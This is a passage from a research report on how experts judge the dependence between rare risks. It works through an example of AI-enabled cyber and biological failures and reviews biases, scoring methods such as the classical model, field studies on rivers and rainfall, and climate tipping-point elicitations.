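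Once the experts have agreed on the totals, filling in one cell fixes the other three. P(B given A), 20/100, and P(A given B), 20/50, can't conflict because both come from the same cell. The expert also sees that B happens in 30 of the 900 periods without A. People otherwise tend to confuse this probability, about 0.033, with the marginal probability of B, 0.05. In other experiments, people contradicted themselves more when they had to give more conditional probabilities, or more probabilities of events *not* happening, and P(B given not A) has both difficulties.

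The table does nothing for accuracy, since any whole number from 0 to 50 in the top left cell gives a coherent table.

In the small test mentioned earlier, people answered noisy-OR questions for Bayesian networks more accurately than ordinary conditional-probability questions. But the experimenters assumed that the system people were judging followed the noisy-OR formula. The result therefore shows that people can supply the formula's inputs, but it doesn't support using the formula when causes amplify each other.

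### Reading the condition backwards

The best-known mistake with conditional probabilities is confusion of the inverse, in which a person gives P(A given B) when asked for P(B given A). Most of the evidence comes from medicine. In a study by Eddy (1982), doctors confused the probability of a positive X-ray given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive X-ray.

Confusing the inverse multiplies the answer by the probability of the event after "given", divided by the probability of the other event. In the worked example this ratio is 2, so an expert in the intermediate case would answer 0.40 instead of 0.20 and double the joint probability. If B had a probability of 0.01, the mistake would multiply the joint probability by ten. The mistake exaggerates the answer when the event after "given" is the more common one and understates it when that event is the rarer one.

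Werner and colleagues review several explanations. People may treat two things that resemble each other as interchangeable, or may start from whichever group comes to mind more easily. They may also confuse the order in which events happen with the order in which they learn about them. For example, a doctor sees the test result first, although the disease came earlier.

People who investigate cyberattacks are in a similar position, because they start from an attack and work out afterward whether AI played a part. They therefore know best the probability of a cause given a failure. In the worked example's Bayesian network, the probability of a bad cyber failure if highly capable AI without safeguards is widely available, P(A given D), is 0.4. The probability that such AI is widely available if there is a bad cyber failure, P(D given A), is 0.8. An investigator who answered 0.8 when asked for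 P(A given D) would imply, with P(D) at 0.2, that P(A) is at least 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, well above the agreed 0.10.

People also prefer to reason from causes to effects. Tversky and Kahneman (1980) asked people to compare the probability that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does with the probability that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. Of the 165 people who answered, 75 correctly chose "equal". Another 69 thought the first was more probable, which runs from cause to effect, and only 21 chose the second. Werner and colleagues caution that difficulties with the wording may explain part of the result.

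In the worked example, this bias probably inflates P(B given A), because it is much easier to tell a story in which a cyber failure shuts down hospital networks and an outbreak gets out of hand than one in which an outbreak leads to a cyber failure. But an expert who gives the easier story the higher probability contradicts the agreed marginals, and asking for both conditional probabilities will reveal the contradiction.

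The setting of a question can change which cause people think of. Einhorn and Hogarth (1986) asked readers to imagine a hammer hitting a watch and the glass breaking. Most people would blame the hammer, but if this happens during testing in a watch factory, people more often blame a defect in the glass. Likewise, experts at a workshop on AI catastrophes may attribute a hypothetical cyber failure to AI, a cause that also affects biology, while the same experts at an ordinary security review might think of an unpatched server. The briefing materials could then change the experts' estimates of P(B given A) without adding any evidence.

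### Stories that make two events seem likelier than one

In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a woman who resembles a typical feminist. In one version, about 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. People make the same mistake about medical topics. Most participants in Lagnado and Sloman (2006) thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had more than one heart attack than simply to have had more than one heart attack.

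A different test in the 1983 paper is closer to the worked example, because it asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress about rare political events. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although the second event cannot happen without the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

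Charness, Karni and Levin, in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, repeated the Linda experiment with small payments for correct answers. A significantly smaller share of people committed the fallacy than in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The share fell sharply when participants could consult each other, especially in groups of three rather than two. The paper concluded that the fallacy may matter little in real economic decisions. But the Linda question has a logical answer that one group member can explain to the others. Logic alone doesn't determine the probability of a double failure, so consultation may only remove answers above the limit of 0.05.

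Most overestimates would be below that limit anyway. According to Werner and colleagues, people tend to overestimate the probability that several events all happen and underestimate the probability that at least one does. In the intermediate case these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.13. The two must add up to 0.15, the sum of the marginals, but checking the sum would not catch an expert who answers 0.04 and 0.11, because the errors cancel. Both errors overstate the dependence, and the two answers are consistent with each other.

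Vividness has a similar effect on conditional probabilities. People using the simulation heuristic judge a conditional probability by how easily they can picture the events, and they favor the most coherent story. People may also think recent or memorable cases are common because those cases come to mind more easily. A detailed scenario of two AI-enabled disasters would therefore tend to raise experts' estimates of P(B given A), even if every detail made the scenario less likely. An expert who can't think of a story might estimate too low, since mundane shared causes, such as the same flawed test in both fields, are hard to picture.

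### Seeing links that are absent and missing links that are there

Illusory correlation is a belief in a link that the data do not support. Chapman and Chapman (1969) found that clinicians who used psychological tests reported links between certain symptoms and personality characteristics that were unrelated. The clinicians seem to have expected these links beforehand. Werner and colleagues report that later experiments in different settings confirmed the effect. Illusory correlation would probably lead experts to overestimate the dependence between AI threats. Reports group cyber and biological risks under the same heading, and experts who work on "AI risk" may take that grouping as a sign that the risks themselves are linked. Nobody can show that such a belief is illusory, however, because there are no data to test it against.

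People often use only part of the data in front of them. In an experiment by Smedslund (1963), medical staff learned which patients had a symptom and which had a disease, and then judged whether the two went together. They paid too much attention to patients who had both. Researchers call this the cell A strategy, after the top left cell of the table. In the table above, it means focusing on the 20 periods in which A and B both happen and neglecting the rest. That count alone doesn't show whether A and B are related. If they were independent, we would expect 5 such periods with these marginals, but 20 if A had a probability of 0.40.

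Mandel and Lehman (1998) partly defended the strategy. When two events are both rare, a case in which both happen is much more informative than a case in which neither does. A and B are both rare, so experts would be right to pay special attention to a double failure if one happened.

Some people instead add up the cases that fit a link (both events or neither) and compare them with the rest. This works poorly for rare events. In the table, 890 of the 1,000 periods fit, which looks like a very strong link, but 860 would fit even if A and B were independent.

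Investors also seem to judge dependence by counting. In experiments reported in *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices* (Ungeheuer and Weber, 2017), participants noticed differences in how stocks moved together, but they judged by how often the stocks moved in the same direction instead of by correlation. They diversified more when the stocks moved in the same direction less often, even if the correlation was higher.

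This habit of counting would be a serious problem when judging disasters, which are too rare to affect the count much. Someone who counted would see the same dependence in the Gaussian and Gumbel copulas compared earlier, although extreme damage in both fields at once is much more likely under the Gumbel.

Correlation neglect means treating dependent things as if they were independent. Ungeheuer and Weber's participants did not ignore dependence altogether, so complete neglect is probably too strong a description of how people answer questions about dependence. Neglect is more of a danger when nobody asks about dependence and a reader multiplies the expert's marginal probabilities.

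### Does independence act as an anchor?

People who start from a number often adjust it too little. Analysts usually elicit P(B) just before P(B given A), so an expert may start from a P(B) of 0.05 and stay too close to it. The estimates in Clemen and Reilly's table fit this account, since the students underestimated both strong correlations. But they also fit a simpler explanation. Even careless guesses with no anchor would be too low on average, because nobody can overestimate a correlation of 0.95 by more than 0.05, but people can underestimate it by much more. For the weakly correlated pair, where there was room for error on both sides, two of the three forms of question produced averages above the true value.

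Better evidence comes from experiments on how people revise their beliefs. Edwards (1965) and others found that when people get new evidence, they change their probabilities less than Bayes' theorem requires. In a 1970 experiment by DuCharme, participants judged from a person's height whether the person was a man or a woman. They underestimated the number of tall men and overestimated the number of tall women.

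In the Bayesian network from the worked example, learning that A happened should raise the probability of D, the spread of capable AI without safeguards, from 0.2 to 0.8. An expert who raises it only halfway, to 0.5, would estimate P(B given A) as 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0125 = 0.106 instead of 0.1625. This would understate the dependence between A and B by about half.

People make the opposite mistake when they predict one quantity from another. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) found that people predict the same relative position on the second scale as on the first. If the correlation between height and weight is 0.5, the best guess for the height of a man whose weight is one standard deviation above average is half a standard deviation above average. People guess close to a full standard deviation. In the intermediate case, cyber damage at its 95th percentile would mean that biological damage is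 most likely to be around its 80th percentile. An expert who answers "95th" has described perfect dependence, probably without meaning to.

Questions about joint events and vivid scenarios probably raise estimates of dependence, and questions that begin from the marginal probably lower them. An analyst who asks only one form of question gets that form's bias, and the size of that bias for A and B is unknown. Comparing the same expert's answers to different forms gives some idea of how much the form matters. For example, an expert might give a joint probability of 0.04 but a P(B given A) of 0.12, which implies a joint probability of only 0.012 if P(A) is 0.10.

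### Remedies and how much they helped

Asking more people is the most effective remedy that has been tested. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, compared averaging over several experts with averaging over several ways of asking the question. Both made estimates of correlation more accurate, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more than adding ways of asking.

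Clemen and Reilly's table supports the same conclusion. The average student's error was about 0.24, but the error of the average of all 58 students was only 0.10 to 0.13, depending on the question. Averaging over the three forms of question as well gives an error of about 0.10, hardly better than the best single form. The pooled estimates were still well below the true values for the two strong correlations, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that most people share.

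Winkler and Clemen got the most accurate averages by including only the experts who did particularly well individually. Doing this requires a record of how well each expert has judged dependence, and an analyst working on AI threats would have to build that record from judgments about other topics.

Training in a particular form of question helps, and so does experience with the quantities, though Clemen, Fischer and Winkler found that experience improved performance only "somewhat". Averaging one person's answers to several forms of question can also help. Clemen and Reilly recommend a version of this in which the analyst converts the expert's rank correlation into another form and asks whether the result still seems right. In the worked example, the analyst would tell an expert who gives a rank correlation of 0.49 that, under a Gaussian copula, it implies a 20% chance of a bad biological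 failure after a bad cyber one.

A popular remedy for confusion of the inverse is to replace percentages with frequencies in a group of cases, such as "of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease and 8 of those test positive". Weber, Binder and Krauss, in a paper collected in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019), report that frequencies raised the share of people who solved such problems from 4% to 24% across earlier experiments. Many of those who still got the answer wrong had translated the frequencies back into probabilities before calculating.

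These problems also supply all the numbers, so they test whether people can combine probabilities, whereas an expert on A and B must first estimate the probabilities. Frequencies may still help by making it clearer which event is given, as in this question: "Imagine 100 five-year periods in which cyber defenses fail badly. In how many of them do biological defenses fail badly too?"

The evidence on graphics is mixed. Gokhale and Press (1982) showed people plots of paired data and asked for the correlation. Clemen and Reilly cite this experiment as evidence that people with statistical training can do this reasonably well, while Werner and colleagues cite it as evidence that even trained statisticians find it difficult. Meyer, Taieb and Flascher (1997) found that people looking at such a plot judge how far the points are from a perfect relationship, rather than the dependence itself. For A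 and B, an analyst could plot only simulated points, so the plot would show experts what their own answers imply.

Other suggested remedies include having experts think through alternative scenarios, recruiting people from different backgrounds, and splitting a judgment into prior odds and the strength of the evidence. Werner and colleagues draw these mostly from research on judging single quantities, and give no measurements showing that they improve judgments of dependence.

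### From students and stocks to AI threats

Most participants in the comparisons of question forms were students, few of whom knew the subject well. Only 14 of Clemen and Reilly's 58 students reported any experience in the securities industry. Specialists might do better, but many of the mistakes come from misreading a question or preferring a good story, and subject knowledge does not obviously protect against either. The doctors who confused a conditional probability with its inverse and the analysts who committed the conjunction fallacy about Poland were working in their own fields.

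The ranking of question forms is less likely to carry over. One of the direct question's main advantages was that the students could give any correlation from −1 to 1 without contradicting themselves. This isn't true for two yes-or-no events, because their marginal probabilities limit the correlation. Asking about the damages X and Y restores the full range but again requires choosing a copula family, and that choice can matter as much as the students' errors.

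The laboratory quantities were also familiar and varied from person to person or month to month, so participants could draw on many remembered cases. Clemen and Reilly checked the students' answers against 20 years of returns, most of which came from ordinary months. An expert could do well on such a test without knowing whether two quantities reach their extremes together.

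## Field studies that checked experts' dependence judgments against outcomes

Testing specialists on questions about their own field is fairer than testing students on questions about stocks, but few such tests of dependence judgments exist. The research network Experts in Uncertainty notes that analysts commonly ask experts to judge dependence, but calls empirical control of the answers "very much lacking". The existing checks grew out of a method for scoring experts on single quantities.

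### How the classical model scores and weights experts

Roger Cooke set out the classical model in 1991. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method that evaluates experts' performance when combining their answers. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity the analyst wants to know and for a set of seed questions. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, 5% of the true answers to the seed questions should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the 95th.

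The first score, statistical accuracy, compares these shares with the actual ones. TU Delft's *Computing calibration scores* gives the formula:

accuracy = 1 − F(2 × m × I(s, p))

Here m is the number of seed questions, p the four expected shares and s the four observed ones. I(s, p) is the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges, and F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten seed questions, an expert scores 0.83 if one true answer falls below the range, four fall in each middle part and one falls above. An overconfident expert, with three below, two in each middle part and three above, scores 0.002. The score is a p-value, so it allows for the small deviations that even a perfectly calibrated expert will show by chance.

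The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution. It keeps experts from earning a high weight by giving ranges so wide that they can't be wrong. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. The combined distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Statistical accuracy usually determines the weights because it can vary between experts by a factor of a million or more, while informativeness seldom varies by more than a factor of about five.

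None of this tests how well experts judge dependence. An expert could give excellent distributions for cyber damage X and biological damage Y without knowing whether the two kinds of damage rise together.

### A score for dependence

Morales-Nápoles and Worm extended the method in 2013 by replacing seed questions about single quantities with a seed correlation matrix, a table of correlations that the analyst knows and the experts don't. The dependence-calibration score is one minus the Hellinger distance between the true matrix R and the expert's matrix E. Under a Gaussian copula it is

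score = 1 − √(1 − |R|^(1/4) × |E|^(1/4) / |½R + ½E|^(1/2))

where the vertical bars mean the determinant. For two quantities the determinant is one minus the squared correlation. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7:

| Expert's correlation | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.36 |

The score penalizes claims of near-perfect dependence much more heavily than ignoring dependence. In the intermediate case of the worked example, the latent correlation between X and Y is 0.51, yet an expert who believes they are independent would get a respectable-looking score of 0.80. That expert would put the joint probability of A and B at 0.005, when it is really 0.02.

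A simpler score based on the determinant alone would not work, because very different matrices can share a determinant. Morales Nápoles's *Measuring Experts’ performance in assessing dependence* gives an example with three quantities that are all positively related. An expert who thinks the first is unrelated to the other two, and that those two move in almost exactly opposite directions, would give a matrix with the same determinant.

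The score also depends on the number of quantities, so a 0.44 for nine rivers can be a better performance than a 0.69 for a single pair. Because the score relies on the Gaussian assumption, two experts who give the same correlations get the same score, even if only one of them thinks that disasters strike together.

### The air-pollution study

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested 14 people in the Netherlands: nine graduate students with training in statistics and five researchers. The subject was sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and fine-particle pollution in Alabama. The study used two versions of a network with six variables. The first came from real data, and the second kept the same marginal distributions but changed the strengths of the relationships and made one of them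 negative.

They split the participants into two groups of seven. Each group answered one kind of question about the first version and the other kind about the second:

- **Conditional exceedance.** Among the samples in which emissions from one group of plants are above their median, in how many is pollution above its median? Later questions added conditions, up to five.
- **Correlations and ratios.** What is the rank correlation between emissions from one group of plants and pollution? For the other plants, what is the ratio of their rank correlation with pollution to the first one?

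| | Real relationships | Altered relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, correlations and ratios | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Average error, conditional exceedance | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Average score, correlations and ratios | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Average score, conditional exceedance | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Direct questions produced significantly smaller errors on individual correlations, but only for the real relationships, and the difference disappeared in the scores for the whole matrix. Neither method was clearly better, so the study supports direct questions less strongly than the laboratory experiments did. The errors were also large, averaging 0.4 across all four groups. Business students judging stock returns had an average error of about 0.25, though some of the correlations in this study were harder to judge because they were conditional on several other variables.

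Individual scores varied widely around the averages. When asked directly about the real relationships, the best participant scored 0.87 and the worst 0.09. Only the best participant's matrix passed a statistical test of whether it could have come from the true model, and only when the test assumed a sample of no more than 300.

Twelve of the 14 participants came closer to the real version than to the altered one. Morales-Nápoles and colleagues point out that the real version made more physical sense. If that is the reason, the participants were relying partly on their knowledge of how pollution behaves, which helped them less with the altered version.

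### Rivers, rain and roads

The most encouraging result comes from a flood-risk study, *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025), in which seven specialists judged how peak flows in ten tributaries of the Meuse rise and fall together. Each expert drew a network on a computer and assigned rank correlations to its arrows, while the software kept the correlation matrix valid. They finished within half an hour, although the researchers had worried that ten rivers would be too many.

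The researchers then compared the experts' answers with 106 recorded high-water events, leaving out one tributary whose record was too short. The seven experts scored between 0.17 and 0.44. For comparison, the researchers generated random networks with no negative correlations, and only 5% of these scored above 0.15. All seven experts beat that threshold, but it is a low bar, because anyone with a map can guess that neighboring rivers flood together. A rule that gave every pair the same moderate correlation would have been a harder benchmark.

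The experts were judging something they knew well and had recent experience of. The session took place a year after the flood of July 2021, which the existing model for estimating design discharges had not captured, according to *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok, 2024). The comparison covers ordinary high water much more than floods that severe, and the software uses a Gaussian copula, which rules out tail dependence.

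A study of Dutch rainfall tested experts' judgments of tail dependence. In *Characterization of Precipitation through Copulas and Expert Judgement for Risk Assessment*, Morales-Nápoles, Paprotny and colleagues (2017) questioned eight specialists in hydrology, climate and weather. One question was how often a shower in the longest 5% is also in the heaviest 5%. If length and heaviness were independent, the answer would be 5%. The experts' combined answer, weighted by their performance on seed questions, was 30%, while the records show about 60%.

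The experts erred in the same direction on a second question, about showers shorter than the median. Only about 0.2% of these are among the heaviest 5%, but the average answer was about 1.5%, and all eight experts guessed too high. They understood that longer showers bring more rain but underestimated how strongly the two are related. Their answer for the joint extreme was too low by a factor of two, on a subject with decades of records. An error of the same size in the worked example would turn a true P(B given A) of 0.30 into 0.15. The researchers defined a "shower" in a way that specialists don't normally use, which may explain some of the error.

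The evidence from transport is weaker. Nogal (2019) used the dependence score with five transport experts on an Irish road network. The experts answered six seed questions about dependence before judging how the network's vulnerability is related to accessibility and reliability. The seed answers came from simulated traffic, so the score measured agreement with a model of the roads. No one can observe vulnerability directly, so the experts' judgments about it could not be checked.

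Experts have supplied the conditional probabilities for a model of aviation accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Four experts supplied 16 rank correlations for a model of earth dam safety in Mexico. Morales Nápoles gives no performance scores for either model. The joint data are missing in both cases, which makes them closer to the AI case than the river studies are, but also means they provide no evidence on whether the experts were right.

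### Skill with single quantities and skill with dependence

The air-pollution, rainfall and Meuse studies scored their experts on both ordinary seed questions and dependence judgments. They give little support to the idea that experts who do well on ordinary seed questions also judge dependence well, so an analyst who has only those questions may not be able to identify the experts who do.

In the air-pollution study, one participant scored 0.71 for statistical accuracy, and nobody else in either group reached 0.04. The classical model would have given this person all the weight in the group. Their dependence scores were 0.12 and 0.09, the second worst and the worst in the group. In the rainfall study, the expert with the largest weight was among the weakest on dependence, although the expert with the second largest weight was good at both. In the Meuse study, one of the two experts who were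 least accurate on river discharges ranked second on dependence. The rank correlation between the two skills was 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven people.

The two skills are not well correlated in the air-pollution study's published scores, although Rongen and colleagues describe the study as having found that they generally were. Ranking the participants on both skills within each group gives correlations of 0.18 and 0.21 for one group and −0.32 and −0.13 for the other.

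One likely reason is that the two scores penalize different faults. Statistical accuracy mostly penalizes overconfidence, meaning ranges that are too narrow. The Meuse experts gave each correlation as a single number without a range, so an overconfident expert who knew which rivers flood together could still score well on dependence. For AI threats, a good record on seed questions, such as how many software flaws will be published next month, is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's P(B given A).

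### Does weighting by performance help?

Weighting the experts seemed to help a great deal in the air-pollution study. A simple average of their matrices scored between 0.37 and 0.74 in the four cases, and the weighted combinations scored between 0.52 and 0.95. But the researchers chose the weights using the same true matrix that they then scored the results against, which made it easy to favor the best expert. In both cases with altered relationships, the procedure gave the best expert all the weight.

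On the Meuse the advantage disappeared. The simple average scored 0.439 and the weighted average 0.437, both close to the best expert's 0.444. Even keeping just two experts, chosen using the known answers, raised the score only to 0.468. Most of the gain came from averaging itself, and adding experts beyond the third helped little. Weighting became useful when the researchers added an imaginary expert who performed very badly.

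Rongen and colleagues also searched by computer for the best possible weights. The search gave a large weight to the lowest-scoring expert because that expert's correlations were too high and the others' were too low, so the errors canceled. Scoring experts individually cannot identify such combinations. For a panel on AI threats, the practical lesson is to use several experts and exclude anyone who is clearly confused. These results give little reason to use finer weights.

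### Conditional forecasts that someone could score

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets offer another kind of check, because their forecasts can be compared with what later happens. The forecast closest to P(B given A) is a conditional one, which answers a question such as "If A happens by a certain date, will B happen?" If A doesn't happen, the organizers cancel the question and it can't be scored.

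Some forecasting platforms ask such questions in pairs, with one forecast for B if A happens and one for B if A does not, and score only the forecast whose condition is met. With the probabilities of the worked example, nine times out of ten that would be P(B given not A), the less informative of the two. This forecast would be 0.033 in the intermediate case and 0.05 under independence, and telling these values apart takes a very long record.

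Checking a conditional forecast against outcomes takes many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives events like B a probability of 0.20 given events like A, another gives 0.05, and the first is correct. Under the usual squared-error (Brier) score, the first forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 115 scored questions. A question is scored only if its condition occurs, so if each condition has a one in ten chance, the forecasters must answer about 1,150 independent questions. A tournament can reach that number with common events such as elections and interest-rate decisions, but not with disasters.

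In combinatorial prediction markets, participants trade on one joint distribution over many events, so a change to one probability carries through to the others. George Mason University ran two in the 2010s with funding from US intelligence, DAGGRE for world events and SciCast for science and technology. Suppose such a market starts with events A and B independent, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05, and a participant raises P(B given A) to 0.20. The market then automatically moves P(B) to 0.065 and P(A given B) to 0.31, which prevents the inverse-probability mistakes seen in the laboratory.

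The drawback is that the incentive is weak. Under the logarithmic rule that suits such markets, with a scale of 100 points, this participant would gain 139 points if both events happen, lose 17 if only A does, and get nothing if A doesn't happen. If 0.20 is correct, the expected gain is 14 points once A has happened but only 1.4 beforehand. Someone who wants to climb the rankings would do better to work on almost any other question. A good overall record for such a market is also weak evidence that its conditional probabilities are accurate, because most of the record comes from forecasts of single events.

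Werner and colleagues raise a further problem with adding up scores across questions. The total rewards both calibration and the ability to sort events into likely and unlikely ones, so a forecaster who sorts well can get a high total even if their probabilities don't match how often the events happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional forecasts differently. In its conditional trees, experts look for earlier events that would most change their probability of a distant outcome, then forecast the outcome along each branch. Three yes-or-no events in a row make eight paths, and only one of them will happen, so the forecasts on the other seven can't be scored. For trees about AI, the final outcome is also still far off. Until it is known, the method shows which events would change experts' forecasts, but not whether their conditional probabilities are right.

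### Do seed questions carry over to events without precedent?

The classical model assumes that experts' performance on seed questions predicts their performance on the questions of interest. Cooke's critics and defenders have argued about this for years, mostly by hiding some seed questions, computing the experts' weights from the rest, and checking how well the weighted combination of their judgments does on the hidden ones.

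Robert Clemen tested performance weights in 2008 by leaving out one question at a time, and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, so the combination relies more on that expert when predicting the answer to that question.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, held out larger sets of questions from 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on an index that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, which is strong evidence that the weights contain some real information. But on the held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations were less statistically accurate than the equal-weighted ones, and they scored higher because their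 distributions were about twice as informative. Someone estimating the chance of a catastrophe may not want to give up accuracy for informativeness. Hartley and French (2021), in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts*, describe a rival approach that uses the seed questions to correct the experts' judgments and groups experts whose judgments are correlated.

Both sides of this dispute rely on hidden questions from the same questionnaires, whose answers somebody already knew. These tests all concern single quantities, and none covers an event that has never happened.

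There is one small piece of evidence on whether skill at judging dependence carries over from one task to another. In the air-pollution study, participants who were most accurate on one version of the network tended to be most accurate on the other, with rank correlations of 0.43 in one group and 0.83 in the other. Participants were less accurate on the version that departed from reality. Seed questions may therefore help an analyst choose between experts but overstate how accurate those experts will be on unfamiliar problems. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each group had only seven people and the study used two versions of a single network.

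Familiarity and feedback seem to improve experts' dependence judgments. *Eliciting multivariate uncertainty*, the 2018 chapter by Werner and two colleagues, attributes the good results for direct correlation questions to people's familiarity with the relationships, and cites weather forecasters who became accurate judges of correlation because they got frequent feedback. Experts get no such feedback on simultaneous cyber and biological disasters.

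Rongen and colleagues advise choosing seed questions as close as possible to the target. For A and B, an analyst could use the correlation between monthly counts of newly published software flaws and of ransomware attacks, or between disease outbreaks in neighboring countries. But each pair comes from a single field and, like the stock returns used in the laboratory, tests judgments of ordinary months much more than of extremes.

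Dependence can also change after the period used to score the experts. In the Dutch records, the rank correlation between a shower's length and its rainfall fell from 0.69 in 1951–1980 to 0.64 in 1981–2013, while the chance that an extremely long shower was also extremely heavy rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61. Dependence weakened in the middle of the distribution and strengthened slightly in the tail, even though rain doesn't adapt to the defenses people build against it.

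## Case studies of judging dependence for events without a record

The rainfall experts could draw on decades of observed showers. Analysts of climate change, nuclear accidents and bioterrorism have had to ask experts about events with no such record, and governments have used some of the answers.

### Climate tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small change shifts a large part of the climate system into a different state. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked 52 scientists about five such shifts: a near shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation (the currents that carry heat northward), the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, a dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a more persistent El Niño. The scientists filled in a computer questionnaire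 in 2005 and 2006, choosing the events they felt able to judge. Nine declined to give any probabilities, leaving 43.

Each expert gave a lowest and a highest probability for an event under three levels of warming up to the year 2200. A third of these intervals covered at least half the range from 0 to 1. The experts then considered the events in pairs. If they learned that one event had already been triggered, would their probability of the other go up, go down, possibly do either, or stay the same? Those who expected a change gave bounds on a factor:

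factor = P(B given that A happened first) / P(B)

In the intermediate case of the worked example, the factor would be 0.20/0.05 = 4.

Unlike Roponen and Salo's ratio, this factor can differ between the two directions, because of the words "happened first". The experts thought that meltwater from Greenland could make a shutdown of the circulation up to ten times as likely, while a shutdown, which cools Greenland, could make the loss of its ice as little as a tenth as likely. These answers would contradict each other as plain conditional probabilities, just as Gordon's two judgments about plastics and government intervention did, but both can be true as statements about how the earlier event affects the later one. The analyst therefore has to keep track of the order of events when calculating a joint probability.

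In 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of the five events, a majority of respondents expected the first event to affect the probability of the second. In seven of those 12, the majority expected the first event to make the second more likely. In the other five, the prevailing view was either that the second event would become less likely or that the direction was uncertain. For the effect of West Antarctic ice loss on the Atlantic circulation, the factors ranged from 0.3 to 3, so the experts could not say whether the first event would triple the probability of the second or cut it by 70%. The probability of both events occurring could therefore be higher or lower than if they were independent.

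The published ranges also understate the disagreement, because Kriegler and colleagues combined factors only from experts who agreed with the majority about the direction. If six experts expected an increase and four a decrease, the range would include only the factors from the six who expected an increase.

To keep the task simple, the researchers asked the experts for one factor per pair of events, covering all three levels of warming. This limits what can be learned from the factors. At the highest level of warming, most experts put the probability of each of the five events above 0.1, so a tenfold increase is impossible. The researchers tested separately how much using a single factor mattered.

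The other feature is that the experts judged each event with the level of warming already given, and warming drives all five events. The factors therefore describe only how one event affects another, and leave out most of the dependence that warming creates. In the Bayesian network from the worked example, an expert who already knew that capable AI without safeguards was widely available would give a factor of 1, while one who did not know would give 0.1625/0.05 = 3.25. A reader who assumed the factor of 1 captured all the dependence would badly underestimate the chance of a double failure.

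Kriegler and colleagues used the answers to calculate the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. Their most cautious lower bounds were 0.16 for warming of 2 to 4 °C and 0.56 for more than 4 °C. The upper bounds were close to 1 and so were uninformative.

### What later models did with the answers

Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, put the factors into a simple model of four of the events, leaving El Niño for a separate check. Each part of the climate has a state x, which is about −1 when it is intact and about +1 when it has tipped. Its rate of change, apart from a constant for how fast it responds, is

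−x³ + x + 0.385 × (warming / critical warming) + d × sum of (s/10)(x of each neighbor + 1)

Here s is the strength of a link, drawn at random between 1 and the experts' largest factor, and d is an overall strength between 0 and 1. The modelers varied d because nobody knows its value. A part tips once the last two terms add up to 0.385.

Suppose a link has s = 5, meaning the experts thought that the first part's tipping would make the second's five times as likely. When the first part tips, the last term rises by about d. This lowers the second part's critical warming by about a quarter if d is 0.1 and by about half if d is 0.2. If d is 0.4, the second part tips without any warming. The effect of the same expert answer therefore depends heavily on d, which no expert gave.

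In 3.7 million simulations, at least one part tipped at up to 2 °C of warming in 61% of cases. Two or more parts tipped in a cascade in 39% of cases when d ranged up to 1, but in only 5% when d stayed below 0.1. The links hardly affected the chance that at least one part tipped, but they almost entirely determined the chance that several tipped together. Wunderling and colleagues offer the model as a source of hypotheses, not as a forecast. Their qualitative finding that the links mostly make the system less stable is more robust, because they ran the model with every combination of signs for the links whose direction was unclear. These were two of the seven links between the four parts, and three links once they added El Niño.

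Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss (2026) object in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* that the earlier models added the experts' factors to a physical state, although the experts gave them as multipliers of a probability. Their model applies the factors to the probability that each part of the climate system collapses in a given year, but the printed formula multiplies that probability by one plus the factor, so a factor of 2 would triple it. They also find that the links between the parts mostly destabilize the climate, with the clearest effects after 2100.

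The experts' answers are now about twenty years old. Wunderling and colleagues knew of no comparable elicitation since, and *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* (2024) calls the original dated. *Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (Lam and Majszak, 2022) raises a more general concern. Experts learn partly from climate models, which experts also build and judge. Modelers tend to discard simulations that show abrupt changes, so experts may be learning from a sample that lacks the events they have to judge.

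Lam and Majszak also examine a technique for reducing overconfidence. The questionnaire told experts to imagine a colleague twenty years in the future judging their work, which encouraged them to give wider intervals. But it also makes experts more likely to understate a danger than to overstate it. That may be normal caution for a scientist, though it is less clearly right for someone planning defenses.

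### Dependence in the tail of sea-level rise

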